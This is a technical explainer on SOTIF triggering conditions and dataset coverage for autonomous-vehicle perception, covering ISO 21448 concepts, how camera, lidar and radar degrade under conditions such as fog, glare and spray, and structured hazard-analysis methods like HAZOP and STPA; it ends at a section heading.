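# SOTIF triggering conditions and dataset coverage for perception models in autonomous vehicles

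## What SOTIF asks of a perception system

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of road-vehicle safety that covers dangers arising when nothing in the vehicle has broken. A camera, its computer and the software can all work as specified, and the car can still miss a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun. In ISO 21448, the international standard for SOTIF, the low sun is a *triggering condition*. Developers who follow the standard search for such conditions and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. When the car's perception relies on machine learning, much of that argument concerns whether the recordings used to develop the model contain the conditions the car will meet, and how to show that they do.

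Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give a simple example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A driver-assistance function keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but its radar has a field of view too narrow for curves. On a curved road, the radar detects a slower vehicle in the same lane late, so the car brakes too late and hits it from behind. The example is hypothetical but plausible. A car at 130 km/h, the top speed in their specification, gains about 14 metres every second on a lorry doing 80 km/h, so each second of late detection shortens the gap by that much.

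### From triggering condition to harm

ISO (2022) built ISO 21448 around a cause-and-effect model. Applied to the radar, it looks like this:

| Link in the chain | Meaning | The radar case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit of technical capability, that a triggering condition can activate | A field of view too narrow for the curve |
| Triggering condition | The specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency | A slower vehicle ahead in the lane, on a curve |
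| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one element of the system | The radar reports the vehicle late |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle as a whole then does | The car brakes too late |
| Harm | Injury to people | Someone is hurt in the rear-end collision |

The insufficiency is present on every trip, but it is harmless until the car meets a slow vehicle on a tight curve. Neither the curve nor the slow vehicle is enough on its own. The standard's definition covers this case because it allows for several conditions coming together gradually before anything goes wrong.

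ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it has this effect. Writers can easily leave out the word "potential". Conrad and Schildbach remark that not all the entries in one published list for a lane-keeping assistant seem to be triggering conditions in the standard's sense.

An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance, and the radar's could be either. It is a performance insufficiency if the specification required detection throughout the curve and the radar cannot provide it, and a specification insufficiency if nobody wrote down how tight a curve the radar had to cover. ISO's example of a specification insufficiency is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it. The distinction is harder to draw for a learned model because its training examples partly specify what it should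 do.

The effect of a radar's weakness also depends on the car's other sensors. If the car has only the radar, late detection directly causes late braking, and ISO calls the weakness a single-point insufficiency. If the car also has a camera that detects the slower vehicle in time, the radar's weakness is dangerous only when it coincides with a weakness in the camera.

Late braking causes injury only if something is in the way and nobody gets the situation under control in time. The function in the example is at Level 2 on the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full), so the driver still has to watch the road and brake if the system is late. ISO classes a driver falling asleep as *indirect misuse*. It is not a triggering condition, because it doesn't make the system brake late and only prevents the driver from stepping in. At Level 4, the system itself has to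 provide the fallback.

In the radar case, the slower vehicle both helps to trigger the error and is what the car hits. In ISO's standard example, the trigger and the dangerous situation are separate. An automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, but a rear-end collision is possible only if another car is following. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard requires a developer who argues that the dangerous situation is rare to account for the statistical dependence between that situation and the triggering condition.

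According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), neither ISO 21448 nor the older standard it builds on defines "hazardous behaviour", although the whole SOTIF model depends on the term. The developer therefore has to decide, for example, how late the car can brake before its behaviour counts as hazardous. This limit can be set in ISO's *acceptance criterion*, which can include physical parameters that mark where a behaviour becomes hazardous.

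### The operational design domain

A driving function only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which its developers specify it, such as roads, weather, traffic and speeds. The ODD that Conrad and Schildbach define for their system covers German motorways with an asphalt or concrete surface and no pedestrians or bicycles, air temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, wind below about 74 km/h, a stated range of road grip, and speeds up to 130 km/h.

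Their table sets no minimum curve radius and does not exclude rain, fog or glare. This is reasonable because they are studying a planner, which computes the car's path, and they assume it receives accurate information. A perception engineer using the same table would have to account for tight curves, rain, fog and glare.

The tight curve is therefore inside the domain, and the developer has to deal with it. Under ISO 21448, the developer can change the system, for instance by fitting a radar with a wider field of view, or restrict the function, perhaps to a lower speed in curves. The system can also hand control back to the driver. Each restriction makes the function less useful, and it protects people only if the car can recognise that it has reached the limit.

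### Why the older standard does not catch the radar

Carmakers already had ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics. It covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 applies if a cracked solder joint disables the radar or a programming error deletes the slower vehicle from its output. ISO 21448 covers cases where the radar performs as specified but its view is too narrow.

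ISO holds that functional insufficiencies, such as a badly chosen field of view, call for different measures from those in ISO 26262. That standard assumes the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it, but in the radar case the function does not deviate from what was intended. ISO concedes that a reader could still interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, because ISO 26262 uses that category for design mistakes and a badly chosen field of view could be considered one.

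*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, works through an example in which the two analyses reach different results. The example is hands-off driving, a feature that lets the driver release the wheel on suitable roads. A perception component classifies whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers take their hands off the wheel where they still need to steer.

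Under ISO 26262, an analyst rates such a hazard by its severity, its exposure (how often the situation arises) and how well people can control it. Together these ratings give a grade from A to D, or the label QM ("quality management"), meaning that no special safety measures are necessary. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis of the same feature found that severe injuries were possible in a situation that drivers can normally control. As they read ISO 21448, this finding requires a closer look at the remaining risk, which they then assumed, for the sake of discussion, was too high. The example shows that a QM label does not remove the need for a SOTIF analysis, but it does not measure how dangerous the feature is.

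### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The radar can supply all four:

- A gentle bend that the engineers have tested and the radar handles is known and not hazardous.
- The tight curve with the slower vehicle, once the engineers have found it, is known and hazardous. This is Area 2.
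- The same curve before anyone had thought of it was unknown and hazardous, which is Area 3.
- Some bend that nobody has examined, and that the radar would handle well, is unknown and not hazardous.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft put to a vote before the final text, numbers the two hazardous areas in its chapter headings, and those numbers are still used. A scenario moves from Area 3 (unknown hazardous) to Area 2 (known hazardous) when the developer discovers the hazard. After that, only a change to the system or its limits can make the scenario non-hazardous.

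The standard therefore sets the developer two tasks. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer evaluates the risk explicitly, and it is acceptable if the probability of these scenarios stays within targets set beforehand. An engineer can test the slower vehicle on the tight curve as often as necessary, varying the speed and the radius. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer has to demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. Since nobody can write a test case for an unknown scenario, this requires, as Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise the standard, statistical testing that represents the possible scenarios well enough to support a conclusion about the unknown ones.

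Shrinking Area 3 is an incomplete goal because its size represents only the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe the harm is. One common scenario can contribute more risk than a thousand rare ones. There is also no official way to measure the area. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the set of hazardous scenarios is.

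*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), another literature review, distinguishes unknown factors from unknown combinations of known factors. An object of a kind that no engineer ever considered would be an unknown factor. The radar's problem is of the second kind, because engineers know about curves and slow lorries but may not have considered them together for this particular radar. A dataset can therefore contain every factor on a checklist and still lack the combination that matters.

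ISO 21448 also does not set an acceptable level of risk. It adopts ISO 26262's definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts". Its example criteria and targets include one accident per X kilometres and no hazardous behaviour in a Y-hour endurance run, without giving values for X or Y. Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles developers use to set these values, such as requiring a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system already in use.

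### What perception models receive, and how they go wrong

A perception model is the learned component that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A camera supplies a stream of images, each a grid of pixels with colour and brightness. A lidar sends out laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in three dimensions, one for each place where a pulse bounced back. A radar does something similar with radio waves. It usually returns far fewer reflections, but each comes with a distance, a direction and a speed towards or away from the car. The model may output lane markings, areas that are free to drive in, or objects with a type, a position and a speed.

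The rest of the car depends heavily on this output. Conrad and Schildbach's planner receives a list of the moving objects around the car every 50 milliseconds. The specification requires this list to be complete, and the planner may assume that everything in it is current and fully correct. If a vehicle is missing from the list, the planner plans as if it were not on the road.

Such an omission, in which the model does not report an object that is there, is a *false negative*. The late radar produces a false negative for as long as it is late. A *false positive* is a report of something that is not there, like the road sign that the braking system took for a vehicle. The term also covers judgements, so the hands-off feature produces a false positive when it classifies an unsuitable road as suitable. Developers can usually trade one error for the other. If a model reports only high-confidence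 detections, the vehicle brakes for fewer phantoms but the model misses more real vehicles. A model can also detect an object but get its position, speed or type wrong, and neither term describes these errors well.

Counting these errors requires a record of what was really there. ISO points out that a complete record exists only in simulation. On real roads, what a car or a human driver perceives is an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". The labels on real recordings come from people or other software, so they contain mistakes too. An error count also doesn't directly measure safety. A model that loses a parked car on the far side of the road for one frame and a radar that loses the vehicle straight ahead for two seconds both produce false negatives, but only the radar's is likely to change how the car brakes.

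Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use "validation" to mean different things, which often causes confusion. In machine learning, the validation set is data kept out of training and used to tune the model, for instance to choose between versions or to decide when to stop training. In ISO 21448, validation is the assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with enough confidence. A model can go through machine-learning validation many times before anyone begins validation in the ISO 21448 sense. It is clearer to call all data that shaped the model, including the validation set, *development data*, and to reserve *verification data* for independent data used to judge the finished model against its safety requirements.

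### The documents

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* came out in January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for guidance that is not yet a full standard. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify the hazard model, and added a chapter on what developers must do once customers are driving the cars.

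ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, and it includes a chapter on datasets.

A revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the project entry at the German standards institute. The study of a working draft started on 3 July 2026, according to the catalogue entry for the new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Because the revision is at an early stage and the scope in the entry still repeats that of 2022, the 2022 text remains the version to use. ISO has also begun to turn its AI specification into a series of full standards. The project for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026.

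### Four answers to the coverage question

None of these documents specifies how much data is enough. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptably low risk, so it calls for an argument specific to each project. If a learned model processes the radar's signals, for example, its developers have to show that their data cover the tight curve and anything else that could make the model fail. Developers and researchers have four main approaches to this problem.

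Developers can list triggering conditions in advance through a structured analysis of the sensors and the driving task, then check the dataset against the list. They can also identify conditions from the trained model's errors. They can use how far and where vehicles have driven to put an upper bound on how often any remaining unknown conditions could occur. Or they can make the car less dependent on dataset coverage by using different types of sensors that back each other up and a monitor that detects when perception has become unreliable.

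## Conditions that impair cameras, lidar and radar

Sensor physics gives developers the best available basis for judging whether a list of triggering conditions, drawn up in advance, is long enough. A car can meet endless situations, but a camera, a lidar and a radar each measure one kind of wave and turn it into data in a few stages. At any stage, the signal from an object can become too weak, change shape or mix with other signals. An engineer can go through the stages one by one and ask what on the road could cause each of these problems.

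*Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), states this view in the most detail. JAMA builds its list by starting from the sensor. An engineer has to translate "rain" into physical effects, such as a weaker sensor signal or less grip between tyre and road. JAMA objects to two other ways of building a list. Long test drives give only statistical assurance, and a factor that never turned up on them can still cause an accident later. Databases of recorded traffic consist mostly of images and trajectories, which often don't show why a perception error happened.

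JAMA draws up a matrix for each sensor. The rows are things that could disturb the sensor: the state of the car and the sensor itself, the surroundings, and properties of the object the car has to recognise. The columns are the ways a signal can go wrong. For radar and lidar, they distinguish between damage to the wanted signal, random noise, and unwanted signals from other objects. For cameras, they are ordered by stage, from the lens through the image sensor and image processing to the recognition software. JAMA grades the effect in each applicable cell as small, medium or great.

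JAMA treats rows that share a column in the matrix as interchangeable because they act through the same mechanism, which turns an endless list into a finite one. A tester can choose one row to represent the others, provided its range is at least as severe as anything in the operational design domain. Legal limits or weather statistics set that range. JAMA gives the example of a road that closes when fog reduces visibility below 50 m, so a tester would not need to test denser fog. Testers also use the mechanisms to limit combinations, pairing two conditions only where their mechanisms could make each other worse.

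ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) takes a similar approach for limited-access highways. One annex covers the physics-based method, and another, the longest, covers critical scenarios related to perception. Both annexes give guidance rather than requirements. ISO's main argument for the approach is that its results can be reused. The analysis depends very little on how a particular system works, so a regulator can apply it to many different cars, although the exact worst-case values still vary with the number and position of the sensors. Researchers have also identified conditions for these three sensors with other methods. *Research on Typical SOTIF Trigger Conditions of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Layer* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses STPA, a structured form of hazard analysis.

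A physical condition causes an error only if its effect reaches the model's output. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xing, Jia et al., 2022) describes this as a chain of events. The condition produces a poor signal, the poor signal degrades the raw data, and the data then lacks features the model relies on, such as edges, colours or shapes. As a result, the model fails to recognise the object or recognises it incorrectly.

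### Cameras

A camera depends on light from other sources, such as the sun, street lamps and headlights. The light passes through the windscreen, if the camera is behind it, and then through the lens to an image sensor. Each pixel collects electric charge during the exposure, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Software then adjusts brightness and colour before the perception model receives the image.

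When a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a low sun, the sun is many thousands of times brighter than the shaded side of their coat. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, so pixels in and around the sun fill up and record the same maximum white, regardless of what else is there. If the camera shortens its exposure to avoid this, too little light reaches the sensor from the coat, and the converter assigns almost the same number to the coat, the legs and the dark background. Light reflected inside the lens also brightens the whole image and reduces contrast. Each of these effects removes edges and textures that distinguish a person from the background, and the model's likely error is a false negative. JAMA grades a late-afternoon sun ahead of the car as a medium effect and reflections of very bright sources inside the lens as a great one.

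In darkness, little light reaches the camera's sensor. The camera can expose for longer, but then moving objects blur. It can also amplify the signal, but this amplifies the noise too.

The glass in front of a sensor can impair perception as much as the scene can. Mud on the windscreen blocks part of the image. A water drop acts as a small lens, so an object appears distorted or in the wrong place. The dashboard can also reflect in the windscreen, which adds a false object over the road. JAMA gives all three conditions its highest grade.

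Many LED lights switch on and off too quickly for the eye to notice, but a camera can capture them while they are dark. If a traffic light flashes 100 times a second and is dark for half of each cycle, each dark interval lasts 5 milliseconds. In bright daylight a camera might expose for only 1 millisecond, so some frames will show no lamp lit, and a model using those frames may report the signal as off. JAMA grades slow flicker as a medium effect for traffic lights and a great one for illuminated signs. An exposure longer than 5 milliseconds would always catch some of the flash, but in daylight it could overexpose the rest of the picture.

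### Lidar

Lidar emits its own light, so darkness does not impair it. Each infrared pulse travels through the air, part of it reflects off an object, and part of that reflection returns to a detector. If the returning peak is clear enough, the sensor computes the distance from the travel time, which is about a third of a microsecond for an object 50 m away. Software then clusters the resulting points, and the perception model classifies each cluster.

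In one of JAMA's test scenarios, the car is following another vehicle, which changes lane and uncovers a stationary object in the road. If the object is a black car, its paint scatters little of the lidar pulse, while a mirror-like finish may reflect the pulse strongly but in another direction. In both cases, the detector receives a peak too weak to separate from the noise and reports no point there. The model gets a few scattered points, or none, where it would normally get the outline of a car, and it may report nothing, with very little distance left for braking. JAMA chose black and mirror-finished cars as its severe cases, along with body shapes that few beams hit squarely.

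Small objects are hard for lidar to detect at long range, even if they reflect well, because the beams spread apart. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between neighbouring lines is about 17 cm at 100 m, so an object 15 cm high can lie between two lines and produce no points. At 50 m the gap is about 9 cm, so at least one line will hit the object. This limit affects the detection of fallen objects on roads. JAMA cites a survey by a Japanese motorway operator in which car parts such as tyres were the second most common kind of fallen object, with 8,900 cases. Some of these parts were more than 15 cm high.

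Spray, rain and snow scatter light out of the lidar beam, which weakens the return from a car behind them. They also scatter some light straight back to the detector, which registers an early peak, so the point cloud contains points where there is only water. A dense plume of spray behind a lorry can produce a cluster of points that resembles a solid object. If the model classifies it as one, this false positive may cause unnecessary hard braking.

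Reflective surfaces can make lidar detect a real object in the wrong place. A pulse may bounce off a puddle, hit a car and return the same way. The sensor computes positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places those points below the road. Sunlight also interferes with lidar because its infrared light reaches the detector as noise. In JAMA's lidar matrix, rain, snow, fog, puddles and direct sunlight all have the highest grade.

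### Radar

Car radar uses radio waves with a wavelength of about 4 mm. JAMA models the power of an echo with the standard radar equation:

P = Pt · G² · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · r⁴)

Here Pt is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain in the object's direction, λ the wavelength and r the distance. The *radar cross-section*, σ, measures how strongly the object reflects radio waves back to the sensor. It depends on the object's size, material, shape and orientation, so a radar that detects a car at one orientation can miss it at another, even at the same distance. The received power is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance, so an object twice as far away returns one sixteenth as much.

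The equation shows why a motorcycle next to a lorry is hard to detect. If the lorry's cross-section is a hundred times the motorcycle's and both are 50 m away, the lorry's echo is a hundred times stronger. The motorcycle would have to come within about 16 m to match it. The lorry's echo forms a broad peak in the data, and the motorcycle's smaller peak is lost near the noise level or under the flank of the lorry's. The software then passes on a single group of reflections, and the model reports one lorry. JAMA applies the same reasoning to a pedestrian who crosses in front of a utility pole.

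Poor angular resolution makes such masking more likely. A radar beam's angular width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. With a 4 mm wavelength and a 10 cm antenna, the beam is about 4 m across at 100 m, wider than a typical motorway lane. Two vehicles side by side at the same distance and speed can therefore merge into one detection. Infrared light has a far shorter wavelength, so a lidar can produce a much narrower beam from a much smaller opening.

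Radar signals can also travel to and from objects indirectly, by reflecting off other surfaces. A reflection off a crash barrier may make the radar report a nonexistent second vehicle, called a ghost, on the far side of the barrier. A reflection off the road can hide a real vehicle, because the direct and reflected echoes arrive slightly out of step and nearly cancel at certain distances. For a sensor and a reflecting point that are both half a metre above a smooth road, this happens at about 128 m, 64 m and 43 m, then at ever closer intervals as the distance shrinks. An approaching car can therefore disappear and reappear repeatedly. Real vehicles reflect from many heights at once, which makes the fading less severe.

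Radar also has difficulty with stopped vehicles because they approach at the car's own speed, as do the road, signposts and bridges. A radar that resolves height poorly has trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a metal sign above the lane. In JAMA's test for this, the car climbs towards a crest with a vehicle and a sign beyond it. The slope points the radar up towards the sign, which strengthens the sign's echo and weakens the vehicle's. To reduce the resulting false alarms, some driver-assistance systems discard stationary returns or give them less weight. This reduces phantom braking, but it can also remove the echo of a stopped car that the radar did receive. Because this filtering is a design decision, two cars with identical radars can differ in how often they lose such echoes.

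### One fog, three sensors

Fog allows a direct comparison. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a black object against the horizon has fallen to 5%. Contrast falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = e^(−βd)

The *extinction coefficient* β describes how quickly fog removes light from a beam. Setting the contrast to 5% gives β = 3 / visibility, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre.

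Now put a car 50 m ahead. For the camera, its contrast is e^(−0.03 × 50) = e^(−1.5), or about 22% of the clear-air value. The lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its return is e^(−3), or about 5%. At JAMA's example of a legal limit, a visibility of 50 m, both figures are much lower:

| Visibility | Extinction per metre | Image contrast of a car at 50 m | Lidar return from a car at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
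| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% of clear-air value | 5% of clear-air value |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% |

In this fog, the lidar return from a car at 50 m is 5% of its clear-air value. The same car would give an equally weak return at about 224 m in clear air, where the return from a surface larger than the beam falls with the square of the distance. A lidar with a clear-air range of 200 m for that car would therefore not detect it at 50 m in this fog.

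The calculation assumes that fog removes visible and infrared light equally. This is reasonable when the droplets are much larger than both wavelengths, as they usually are in thick fog, but less so in fine haze. The calculation also leaves out backscatter. Fog close to the sensor reflects some of the pulse back, so the sensor has to distinguish the car's weak return from the fog's strong one.

Radar is almost unaffected by this because its 4 mm wavelength is much longer than that of light. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is many times the wavelength of visible light, and they scatter light strongly. They are tiny compared with the radar wavelength, so radar waves pass through fog with very little scattering or absorption. JAMA accordingly grades the effect of dense fog as small for radar and great for cameras and lidar. Raindrops can be a few millimetres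 across, close to the radar's wavelength, and JAMA grades the effect of heavy rain on radar as medium.

### Conditions by sensor

The grades in the table below come from JAMA's matrices. Where several entries apply to one sensor, the table shows the highest. "No entry" means the matrix has no matching row.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Sensors with a medium or great effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
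| Water, snow or ice on the sensor or the glass in front of it | Great | Great | Great | All three |
| Mud or dust in the same place | Great | Great | Medium | All three |
| Heavy rain or snow in the air | Great | Great | Medium | All three |
| Puddles and other standing water | Great | Great | Medium | All three |
| Colour and material of another vehicle | Medium | Great | Medium | All three |
| Dense fog | Great | Great | Small | Camera and lidar |
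| Low sun | Medium | Great | None | Camera and lidar |
| Darkness | Great | No entry | No entry | Camera |
| Flicker of LED lights | Great | No entry | No entry | Camera |
| Strong reflector beside a weak one | No entry | No entry | Great | Radar |

JAMA does not express these grades of expected effect as error rates, so a "great" for the camera may not mean the same loss of performance as a "great" for the lidar.

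Even so, the table qualifies the common idea that radar works in all weathers. Fog hardly affects it, but an even film of water or a layer of wet snow on its cover does. Wet snow that sticks to the car is a *common-cause condition*, meaning one that impairs two or more sensors at the same time. Sensors that share a row in the table do not necessarily fail together, because they sit in different places and a wiper may clear the camera's window but not the others. Statistical data are needed to determine how often they do.

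The row for colour and material covers properties that affect each sensor differently. Black paint, for instance, weakens a lidar return, but radio waves mostly reflect off the metal underneath, so a car that is hard for lidar to detect may be easy for radar.

### What physics leaves open

Physics predicts how much a signal degrades. Whether the learned model then makes a mistake is something developers have to measure.

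In the fog example, suppose a camera records brightness on a linear scale from 0 to 255 and the fog behind the car appears at 200. A black car that would be close to 0 in clear air appears at about 155, and any image-processing program can detect that difference of 45 steps. Even with a visibility of 50 m, the difference is about 10 steps, which may still exceed the camera's noise. So the information is often still in the image. A model trained on many foggy scenes may recognise the pale grey shape as a car, while another model with the same camera in the same fog may not.

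ISO 34502 considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. It leaves out problems specific to one system, such as a machine-learning algorithm failing to classify a detected object correctly, and ISO recommends a separate analysis of the system for those. Because of this exclusion, the results can be reused across cars but cannot show how a particular model behaves.

JAMA's camera matrix goes further into the recognition software and includes a column headed "Not in learning data". The column belongs there because a model can fail to recognize a vehicle of unexpected shape even in perfect light. It differs in kind from the columns for refraction or overexposure, though, because an optical engineer can work out from the lens and sensor which scenes will overexpose, but not which objects are missing from a training set.

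The rule that rows in one column are interchangeable is also doubtful for perception models. Fog and blowing sand both reduce contrast, so either can replace the other in a test of the sensor signal. But a model trained on thousands of foggy images and none with sand could respond to the two quite differently. Similarly, two conditions that don't interact physically might still confuse a model when they occur together.

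JAMA checks part of its framework against accident records. Its scenarios for traffic between vehicles cover 99.89% of about a million accident scenes that it derived from Japanese data for 2018 and 2019. This result does not apply to the perception matrices, because the comparison concerns the positions and movements of vehicles. The accidents happened in traffic with human drivers, so they can show that a cut-in is dangerous but not what a lidar would have missed.

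According to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), AI models are far less capable than human drivers of dealing with road conditions they have not met before. Human performance is therefore a poor guide to how a model will cope with a degraded signal.

Xing and colleagues consider it impractical to analyse a recognition algorithm theoretically. They separate errors that begin with a physical condition, such as fog, from errors that begin with the target's own features, where the sensor's data are good but the object resembles its background. Their example of the second kind is the white trailer that a Tesla's camera system failed to recognise against a bright sky in 2016. They assume the worst case for each condition and then assess how likely it is, so their method yields *potential* triggering conditions. They identified 87 for a self-driving sweeping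 vehicle and tested 20 of them in the field, where eight led to risky behaviour. The other 12 may have caused perception errors that the rest of the vehicle compensated for, or they may have been harmless to that system.

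## Deriving triggering conditions by structured analysis

JAMA's matrices start from sensor physics. Researchers have also adapted several general safety analysis techniques to perception. Analysts divide the system into parts, ask the same questions about what can go wrong in each part, and write down the answers so another engineer can check what they considered. They can do this before they have a trained model or a test vehicle.

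ISO 21448 gives developers a list of scenario factors as a starting point. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), the standard also includes cause tree analysis, which works backwards from a bad outcome, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is more exploratory.

### Guide words

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s to examine its plants. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) illustrates the method with a valve. Analysts combine an item (the valve), a parameter (flow) and a *guide word* (too much), then ask what would happen if too much flowed through the valve. The paper notes that the standard guide words don't fit the tasks of an automated vehicle, so the method needs changes.

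*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapts HAZOP to computer vision. It describes vision as a flow of information from a scene to an algorithm and counts anything that loses information as a hazard. It divides the flow into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. The 17 guide words consist of seven standard ones ("no", "more", "part of") and ten about space and time ("close", "faster"). Applying each guide word to each of the 52 parameters gives 884 combinations to interpret.

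The low sun from the previous sections fits this row of their list:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The source is brighter than expected | Too much light in the scene | Lit objects are overexposed |

Other combinations lead to less obvious hazards. When the analysts applied "Close" to the reflectance of objects, they thought of a mirror-like surface nearer to the camera than expected, so that the algorithm mistakes the reflected scene for a real one.

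The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. At least three authors covered each location. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several. The final list had 947 entries.

To check the list, six experts applied it to stereo vision, in which software computes distance from two camera images. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the available images. They then outlined image areas showing these hazards in three public datasets and ran six stereo algorithms. In all 18 comparisons, the error rate was higher in the outlined areas than in the whole image, typically by a factor of about 1.6. Boxes of similar size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image.

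The test showed that the experts could recognise difficult parts of an image, but it could not reveal hazards missing from the list, because the experts outlined only what was on it. Finding those hazards would require starting from the algorithms' worst errors and counting how many match no entry. The reference data for the street scenes was also least reliable where it mattered most, because the distances came from a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces impaired the scanner as well as the algorithms.

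*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to lidar. It made the laser emitter a separate location and added parameters for how a lidar combines single measurements into one point cloud. Five experts produced 136 entries, starting from the stereo-vision list. One entry, under "object, no reflectance", is the general form of JAMA's black car.

The researchers looked for such joint hazards in A2D2, a public driving dataset from Audi. Image classifiers flagged 3,455 of about 41,000 camera frames for overexposure, underexposure or particles such as spray, and people then inspected the corresponding lidar points. They found degraded lidar data in two thirds of the frames flagged for particles, but in only about 8% of those flagged for overexposure. Many of the overexposed frames just contained bright sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure.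 Because people inspected only frames flagged from camera images, the study would have missed scenes in which only the lidar failed.

### Unsafe commands

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing which component controls which, and what feedback each controller receives. They then list the commands that would be unsafe if the controller omitted them, gave them at the wrong time or continued them for too long. Finally, they ask what could cause a controller to do this. They find most of the triggering conditions in this step, as reasons for wrong or missing feedback.

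For the pedestrian in front of the low sun, a row might look like this:

| Unsafe command | State of the controller | Wrong feedback | Potential triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner does not brake for a pedestrian in its path | Its map of the surroundings shows a free road | The camera model leaves out the pedestrian | Low sun behind the pedestrian |

Like Xia and colleagues, Xing and colleagues have used STPA. In earlier work at Tongji University in Shanghai, they used it to identify 16 hazardous events for their self-driving sweeping vehicle. For the triggering conditions, however, they preferred their linear chain of events, arguing that perception processes information in sequence, without interacting with anything outside.

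A perception pipeline is only roughly a linear chain. A camera sets its exposure from earlier images, so when a car leaves a tunnel, a setting that was right a second ago can produce an almost white picture. An STPA diagram would show this exposure control as a feedback loop, and an analyst would have to ask how it could go wrong. The loop is easier to overlook when the pipeline is drawn as a linear chain.

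### Cause-and-effect trees

In a fault tree, engineers write the bad outcome at the top and its causes below, joined by "and" or "or". In an example from Zendel and Murschitz's team, a car hits the one in front if its speed is too high *and* its braking is insufficient. The "and" is useful for SOTIF because a triggering condition can consist of several circumstances, whereas a HAZOP row normally starts from one deviation. ISO 21448 adapts this technique as cause tree analysis. According to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Safety Analysis* (2025), the standard recommends combining cause tree analysis and STPA with statistical analysis.

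Linnhoff, Rosenberger and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed a method of this kind to help test engineers decide which effects a simulated perception sensor must reproduce (*Towards Serious Perception Sensor Simulation for Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, 2021). Contributors first collect chains of cause and effect. Experts then assess in a table which chains are relevant to the planned test. The engineer specifies the sensor model from these assessments, so others can trace each decision.

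The collection, PerCollECT (Perception Sensor Collaborative Effect and Cause Tree), is publicly available on GitHub and has separate trees for lidar, radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. In *Specification of Perception Sensor Simulation*, an entry in the product directory of the automotive standards association ASAM, the company Persival describes using the trees and the relevance table together with SOTIF triggering conditions.

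The spray example from the previous section, written as a chain of this kind, would be:

Spray behind a lorry can scatter some of a lidar pulse back to the sensor early, which adds extra points to the point cloud. If these points form a cluster that resembles an object, the perception model can produce a false positive.

An engineer can follow such a chain forward from the cause to find a condition to test, or backward from an error in a recording to find a possible explanation.

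### Sources, stages and effects

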